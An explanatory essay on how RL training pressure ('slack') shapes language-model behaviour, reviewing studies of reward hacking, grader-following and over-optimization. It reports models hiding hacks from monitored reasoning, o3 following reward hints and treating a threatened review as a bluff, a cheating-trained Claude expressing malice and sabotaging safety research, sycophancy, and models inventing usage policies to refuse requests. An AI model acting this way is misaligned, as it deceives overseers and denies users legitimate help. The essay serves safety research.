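An accident at Google shows how training can change a habit that makes no difference to the final answer. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a post on safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), and a longer document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

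The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

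If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the signs of them, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the hacks it didn't mention quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Hacking-related words fell much more than that, so the model probably wrote less about each hack it mentioned, or thought less about hacking in attempts where it didn't hack.

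If only the final solution is graded, a model gets the same reward for a hack whether or not its reasoning mentions it. Once the grader could see the reasoning, mentioning the hack lowered the reward, and training made such mentions less common. It didn't reduce the hacking itself, perhaps because hacking still gained more reward than it lost. But we can't estimate the slack from this result without knowing the size of the penalty, because a large penalty would change the model's wording even in a run with a lot of slack.

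Similar accidents elsewhere seem to have done less damage. In some of OpenAI's RL training, graders could also see the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the exposure did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other Claude models.

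The size of the reward gap could explain why outcomes differ. Suppose the grader sees the reasoning in 8% of attempts, the model hacks in 5% of attempts, and admitting a hack lowers the reward by 0.1 when the grader sees it. A model that always admits its hacks then loses 0.08 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0004 on average, compared with one that never does. If the grader saw every attempt and the model hacked in half of them, the loss would be 0.05, or 125 times as large. Apart from the 8%, these figures are invented, but a difference like this could make the same mistake harmless in one run and give it a clear effect in another.

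Google now tries to avoid such pressure. It says it doesn't train directly against its monitors or use their outputs as a training signal, so that models' reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*). Mowshowitz thinks such limited use of monitors hasn't put enough pressure on models to degrade their reasoning much, although indirect pressure may be part of why it is getting harder to monitor.

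In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

No one had set out to reward flattery, but users can rate agreeable answers higher, and even a slight preference for them adds up if it appears in a large share of conversations. The episode shows that changing the mixture of rewards can alter a broad trait, but it doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

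### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

If RL acts on small differences in reward, training should strengthen a model's tendency to work out what the grader rewards, because doing so helps a little on many tasks. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research developed a way to measure this tendency.

Simply telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants isn't reliable, because the model may not believe it. So the researchers fine-tuned it on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks that presented the claim as fact. For example, the documents might state that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If f is the feature in question, here list comprehensions,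 the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model shows f when it believes that the grader G wants f and the other authority D wants the opposite. The second is how often it shows f when it believes their preferences are reversed. A model that uses list comprehensions 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second has a gap of 50 points. If the model sided with D, the gap would be negative.

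Both sets of documents discuss both styles, and each set gives the two authorities opposite preferences. This rules out some innocent explanations for why a model might use list comprehensions more, such as having read a lot about them or having inferred that users want them too.

Højmark and colleagues used the method to test three features of coding style on several checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them stayed small and fairly flat.

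The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The researchers taught one copy of the model that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The early checkpoint behaved much the same either way, but the late one's honesty depended heavily on what it had been taught graders reward.

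The researchers tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. Its average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller increase. The researchers also trained three models to please one authority each, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right authority every time.

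*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found the same trend in o3 with a simpler test. The prompt gives an instruction but also hints that a different answer, an odd number, will earn reward. Over the course of RL, the model increasingly followed the hint when it was labeled with a word such as "score" or "grade", but not "cost" or "loss". By the end, it would even decode a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even after being told that this would be misaligned and that a person would review its reasoning. In some cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

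Both studies show that RL strengthened a general habit of following the grader. They don't show how much reward the habit earned in the original run, so we can't tell from them how small a difference in reward was enough to influence that run. The habit may have earned much more reward on some tasks. There is some evidence of how often one frontier model considers its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8.

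That share is large enough for small advantages in reward to matter. In the softmax model, a policy that earns 0.01 more reward needs about 1,200 units of training time to grow from 5% to 50%, compared with 5,400 if it starts at 1%. However, a model can be aware of its grader without acting on that awareness, so 5% is an upper estimate of the share of episodes in which awareness was detected and the model was seeking reward.

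### What RL leaves in place

Other evidence suggests that a lot of what a model does after RL comes from earlier training. RL can fail to teach even a behaviour that clearly raises reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to teach coding models reward hacking through RL. The researchers varied the training settings, the mix of exploitable flaws and the number of tries, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between a flawed grader's scores and a secure grader's, which measures hacking, grew a fifth as fast as the reward. The models hacked more readily only when the prompt told them to look for hacks.

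This fits the timing formula for a policy that starts out rare. The researchers could only do relatively small runs, so a frontier developer's run could be long enough to produce the hacking that theirs did not.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) argues more broadly that pretraining is important. To predict text well, a network has to learn to imitate the many kinds of people and fictional characters who appear in it. Anthropic calls these imitated characters personas. When a user talks to a chatbot, the network continues the dialogue in the voice of one persona, the Assistant. On this account, post-training makes the Assistant more knowledgeable and helpful but mostly keeps it within the range of personas the network learned in pretraining.

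In Anthropic's main example, a version of Claude trained to cheat on coding tasks began sabotaging safety research and expressing a desire for world domination, although the training hadn't involved either. Anthropic thinks this happened because cheating is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who cheats may well be malicious, so training on cheating also strengthened other malicious behaviour. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the model no longer expressed a desire for world domination.

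Training rewarded cheating in both cases, but the cheating implied different things about the character, depending on associations from pretraining. This is an example of slack, because the reward didn't determine which character would do the cheating.

Anthropic also points to human-like habits that developers did not try to teach. Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a tie. False claims like this may persist because there are few training tasks where they could lower the reward.

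Not every unrewarded habit comes from pretraining, though. The final version of o3 sometimes filled its reasoning with odd repeated words, such as "disclaim" and "illusions". In discussing the toy environment, its author notes that these repetitions were relatively infrequent before alignment training, which seems to have made them worse. It's hard to see why a grader would reward them, so they may have been a side effect of training on something else.

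Anthropic is confident that its theory explains an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure that the theory is complete, since post-training might also give a model goals that don't belong to any persona. It also doubts that the theory will keep working as post-training grows, which it says already happened substantially in 2025.

### Whether good traits survive RL

If RL leaves earlier traits in place, developers could make a model well-behaved before RL starts and expect it to stay that way. This is the idea behind alignment pretraining, which builds good behaviour into the base model through its training data. Geodesic Research showed that alignment pretraining works for base models, and reports that frontier developers now use related techniques.

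It has since become more cautious. In its research plans, it says that alignment pretraining isn't enough on its own for models that go through commercial post-training, and that others have already seen the benefits degrade in replications. It now focuses on midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that can use existing models.

Geodesic Research is starting to test how well such preparation holds up. It trains large open-weight models, mostly one with 120 billion parameters, on different mixtures of midtraining and fine-tuning data, then applies RL on long agentic tasks. It wants to find out whether the models avoid trying out misaligned ways of thinking, and whether they resist learning the ones they do try. The group believes no one has yet seriously tested how much protection a good starting point gives.

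The production version of OpenAI's o3 followed the hints in the toy environment less often than the late RL checkpoint, apparently because of later safety training. But *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also quotes an earlier OpenAI finding that reasoning about reward increased again when safety-trained models went through more capabilities training. OpenAI hadn't investigated this in depth. The finding suggests that restraint about rewards can weaken under RL that doesn't reward it, and that the order of the training stages matters.

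### The same reward from different starting points

These findings appear to conflict. In some cases RL changed a model's wording and priorities, and in others it barely changed a model's character. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in the same training runs. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, with RL on the same 48,000 math problems. Both improved at math, but on many tasks outside math and coding, one model got better where the other got worse. On a puzzle called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

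So the reward pushed the two models in the same direction on what it measured, but its effects elsewhere depended on the starting model and the mix of problems. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the effect on how many problems in a programming test the model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

They explain such results with a mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. With a very small KL penalty, RL keeps only the strategies that get the most support from similar training problems, and doesn't change their odds relative to each other. Suppose a language model uses strategy A 50% of the time on some kind of problem, B 30% and C 20%, and similar training problems reward A and B equally but never C. After RL, it uses A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C not at all. It is now better at new problems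 that need B but can no longer solve those that need C, even though C never did worse on those problems.

Qwen's answers showed some of this narrowing. On 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. RL may not have created these strategies, because a strategy that the starting model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases.

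A run can therefore have little slack in what the reward measures but a lot in everything else. This reconciles much of the evidence. Google's penalty changed what the model wrote because the grader had access to that text. Whether Anthropic's cheating model became malicious depended on the prompt, because the grader scored only the cheating.

But even with a lot of slack, RL can change unmeasured behaviour considerably, as it did in both of Cheng, Huang and colleagues' models, because the same parameters produce both measured and unmeasured behaviour. The reward doesn't determine the direction of that change. A developer who wants to preserve honesty through a long run on coding tasks can't assume it will stay the same because the grader doesn't score it.

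The evidence still conflicts on whether post-training mostly refines a character from pretraining. If it does, a model's basic priorities should stay fairly stable, but in the o3 run, sensitivity to the grader grew throughout, even when it went against users and developers. Pretraining may already have produced a character who cares mainly about grades, which RL then selected, or heavy RL may build priorities that no pretrained character had. The experiments on o3 don't distinguish between these explanations, and Anthropic's doubts about longer post-training concern the same question.

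They also don't settle why the model follows its grader. One commenter on the toy environment argued that a schemer would be unlikely to reveal itself by exploiting such an obvious hint, so the model must want something close to reward for its own sake. The environment's author disagreed, because a schemer might correctly judge that developers who caught it wouldn't retrain it extensively enough to change its deeper goals, and so would lose little by exploiting the hint. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't separate the two motives either, because motives that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same reward.

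### What an outsider would need to know

The total amount of RL compute says little about slack in a particular run. To estimate it, an outsider would need several other things:

- **What the grader could see and how it scored it.** This includes the size of any bonus or penalty, and the share of attempts it applied to. Anthropic's long-unnoticed error shows that even the developer may get this wrong.
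- **How many attempts the grader scored.** A run with long tasks may have far fewer of them than its cost suggests.
- **Which settings limited or redirected the updates,** such as a KL penalty, clipping, or a rule that drops solved prompts.
- **How often the starting model followed each rival policy,** and how much reward each policy earned on the actual training tasks. Relative changes aren't enough. Google's 26% rise in signs of hacking could be a rise from 1% of attempts or from 40%.
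- **How many training tasks distinguished the policies.**
- **Checkpoints from throughout the run, and ideally a second run from the same starting model.** Højmark and colleagues could show that the grader gap grew only because they had several checkpoints. A repeat run would help separate consistent effects of the reward from chance.

A developer could also measure slack directly. Before RL, it could fine-tune the model to use two harmless coding styles at known rates, then add a small bonus for the rarer style and record how many steps that style takes to become the more common one. Suppose a style that starts at 10% needs 1,000 steps to reach one half with a bonus of 0.01. The softmax model then predicts about 10,000 steps for a bonus of 0.001, or about 8,200 steps for the original bonus if the style starts at 1%. Testing smaller and smaller bonuses would show where that prediction fails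 and which bonuses are too small to have a measurable effect. The result would apply only to differences the grader can detect, and it might not carry over to habits that are harder to learn than a coding style.

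## Whether less slack is safer

If developers can control how much slack training leaves, they have to decide how much they want. Carlsmith leans toward less, because it would give developers more confidence about which model they will get. But a flawed reward can favour a policy that nobody wants, and then slack may keep training from replacing a well-behaved model.

### The case for less slack

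Relying on slack to produce a good model when training rewards some bad behaviour seems to Carlsmith like wishful thinking. Training may reward bad behaviour because, for example, human raters sometimes prefer dishonest or manipulative answers. He thinks some people accept this but hope the model will turn out well anyway, which can happen only if there is enough slack for training to produce a model that earns less than the maximum reward. More slack makes the model's goals harder to predict, but that is no reason to expect the goals the developer wants.

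One possible answer is that a policy such as "just be honest" is simpler or more natural than the alternatives. Carlsmith notes that some people seem to settle on honesty even though it doesn't always benefit them, but he is wary of this argument too.

Elliott and colleagues give a more formal reason to want less slack. Existing theoretical guarantees of safety assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy, and that this policy is safe. Under the free-energy formula, too little training can still produce a simpler misaligned policy. With a reward gap of 0.01, the misaligned policy would need an LLC advantage of about 3,400 after as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made, and about 30,000 after ten times as many. More training therefore makes a simple but misaligned policy less likely, provided the safe policy earns the most reward.

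The extra confidence covers only what the reward measures, since low slack can't separate exact ties such as the coin-seeker and the gold-seeker.

### The case for keeping some slack

If the grader makes mistakes, the policy with the highest reward is usually one that exploits them. With slack, training can instead produce a policy that the starting model already follows, even if it earns slightly less reward. In Geodesic's simulation of an honest solution and a hack, for instance, some runs learned the honest solution first and shifted to the hack only with further training.

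A KL penalty partly answers the charge of wishful thinking because it favours policies close to the starting model's, rather than letting the model drift toward arbitrary goals. Developers can test the starting model before RL begins, but the penalty's safety then depends on what they know about that model, which may be a lot or very little.

The disagreement therefore comes down to how good the highest-reward policies are compared with the ones the starting model prefers. Suppose a coding model can either solve tasks honestly or hack the tests, and the two policies differ in average reward by 0.05. With a flawed grader the hack earns more, and with a sound grader the honest policy does. The table shows how often the model is honest after training, using the earlier formula in which a KL penalty of strength β lets training multiply the starting odds by exp(Δ/β):

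| Grader | Honest at the start | Honest after training with β = 0.1 (more slack) | Honest after training with β = 0.01 (less slack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 95% | 92% | 11% |
| Flawed | 5% | 3% | 0.04% |
| Sound | 95% | 97% | 99.96% |
| Sound | 5% | 8% | 89% |

Less slack is much worse in the first row and much better in the last. In the middle rows it makes little difference, because the grader and the starting model favour the same policy.

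The example leaves out the main purpose of training, which is to teach the model something it can't yet do reliably. Suppose the model at first fails 89.9% of the time, solves the task honestly 10% of the time and hacks 0.1% of the time, for rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. By the same formula, the trained model solves the task honestly 20% of the time if β is 1, 93% if β is 0.1, 65% if β is 0.05, and less than 1% if β is 0.02. Lowering β increases the pressure toward reward, which at first replaces failures with honest solutions but eventually replaces those with hacks.

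### Over-optimization in language models

Researchers have measured this rise and fall in language models and call it over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then used those as graders in RL. The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the true score rose at first and then fell. They fitted the gain in true score with

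$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b, where d is about 2.7 times as large. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the formula holds that far, a run twice as long as the one that reaches the peak keeps 61% of the peak gain, and a run 2.7 times as long keeps none.

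The same pattern appears in work with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks an answer against. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker judge and had a stronger judge score it every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall, and the score ended near 53%.

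A better grader can move the peak or remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared training runs that differed only in the grader. With a weak grader, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong grader, the score was still improving at the end of the run. This is good evidence that the quality of the reward determines how much pressure is safe.

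But even the strong grader could only check what the rubric listed. Judges who assessed the answers without a rubric preferred the starting model. RL had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The measure of true quality can also be wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models with two kinds of judge. Judges that scored answers without reasoning produced the usual over-optimization. Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring did very well even when graded by the large model used to measure true quality. They had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and praise the refusal. A rising curve may therefore mean only that the model has learned to fool both the training judge and the large model.

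True quality can rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that it can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or fall and then recover. For example, if the grader adds the same constant to every score, it still ranks all the answers correctly, and pressure does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that ranking the best answers correctly matters most. If the grader ranks them backwards, the model looks fine while it stays close to the starting model, but its quality collapses as it moves away.

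### When to stop early

Developers could stop training before true quality declines, but they usually can't measure true quality directly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how wrong the reward can be. They represent a policy by a list η of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. The angle θ between the training reward and the true reward measures how much they disagree.

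The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Training first moves in the direction of the training reward. When it reaches a side, it can only slide along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward. The rule is to stop at policy i as soon as

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in training reward per unit of change in behaviour, and ‖R‖ is the highest possible rate of gain. If the developer believes the angle is at most 30 degrees, training should stop once the reward rises less than half as fast as it could if the sides didn't limit it.

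The same inequality applies to any two policies. If they behave very differently but earn almost the same reward, even a slightly inaccurate reward can rank them in the wrong order. When training has very little slack, such small differences in reward determine which policy it produces.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments. Without it, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is this large because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could decline, even if most would still improve. If the developer underestimates the angle, the protection can fail completely. The frequencies would also be very hard to estimate for a language model.

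Mahmoud and colleagues offer a more practical signal. They show the model the rubric, sample some answers, and measure how much less likely the same model is to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges rated the model highest. The training reward could not be used to find that point, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

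The distance from the starting model is a less reliable signal. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. Its KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01, so a developer waiting for a large divergence would have stopped training too late.

### What developers can change

Developers have several ways to change slack or the reward gaps it applies to, and they affect ties differently:

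| Change | Effect on exact ties | Effect on near ties |
|---|---|---|
| Longer run | Creates no reward gap, though the more common policy may pull further ahead | Lets training act on smaller gaps, including ones due to grader errors |
| Stronger KL penalty | Keeps the starting odds | Increases the reward gap that a rare policy needs to win |
| More distinguishing cases | Break the tie | Widen the gap |
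| Length penalty | Favours the policy with shorter outputs, if they differ | Widens, narrows or reverses the gap |
| Better starting model | Improves the odds of the good policy | Makes a bad policy need a larger gap or a longer run |

**KL penalty.** Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if extreme errors by the grader are rare enough, weakening the penalty keeps increasing true quality. If such errors are more common, a model can get enormous reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with the penalty. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 rules out errors that large, but not ordinary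 hacking.

A strong KL penalty can also preserve the starting model's mistakes. In Li and colleagues' multiplication network, RL suppressed wrong answers that the grader accepted on only one question each. When the penalty's weight, β, was raised to 0.3, RL no longer suppressed them, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training toward parameter settings where small changes have little effect on the objective, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in several experiments with language models.

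Adding distinguishing cases changes the reward gap itself. Adding pressure, for example with a longer run, leaves the gap unchanged but lets training act on smaller gaps everywhere, including gaps that favour a hack.

Suppose a wrong goal lowers the model's average reward by 0.001, because 0.1% of inputs expose it, and a hack raises average reward by 0.01, because the grader is wrong on 1% of inputs. If the right goal and the hack start out equally rare, the softmax model predicts that training takes ten times as long to correct the wrong goal as to adopt the hack. If the developer raises the share of inputs that expose the wrong goal to 2%, the wrong goal lowers average reward by 0.02. Training then corrects it in half the time it takes to adopt the hack, so the developer can stop training before the hack takes over.

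Making the inputs harder doesn't have the same effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that chose the maze levels where the agent earned the least reward, instead of those where it fell furthest short of the best possible score. In the game with the cheese in the corner, around 80% of the levels the adversary chose were impossible to solve in most versions of the experiment, and the agents performed poorly even on ordinary levels.

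The grader must also give the right reward on the added cases, and some corrections help much more than others. Li and colleagues compared two fixes that removed equally many grader errors. One stopped the grader from accepting a wrong answer that it had accepted on every question, and the other stopped it from accepting wrong answers that each worked on only one question. After RL, the network was more accurate with the first fix than with the second, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one. The grader gave scores of at least 97% in both cases, so the developer would not have noticed the problem from them.

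A length penalty helps only if the bad policy writes more than the good one. It favours any hack that is shorter than the honest solution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods that train directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. The correction did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

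**A better starting model** is the only change in the table that can favour good behaviour without using the grader's judgement. In the earlier example with a flawed grader and β = 0.01, a model that starts out honest 95% of the time ends up honest 11% of the time, while one that starts at 99.9% ends at 87%. Without a KL penalty, the hack still takes over eventually, and a better start only delays it. In the softmax model, a hack that starts at 0.1% takes about 40 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 5%.

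Geodesic Research is still testing how much protection such a start gives in practice. A commenter on its plans distinguished flaws in a reward that denser testing would find from situations that the reward's designers never considered. A developer can't deliberately write distinguishing cases for those situations. If the reward is wrong in one of them, the model's earlier good habits may be the only protection, and they survive only if training leaves enough slack.
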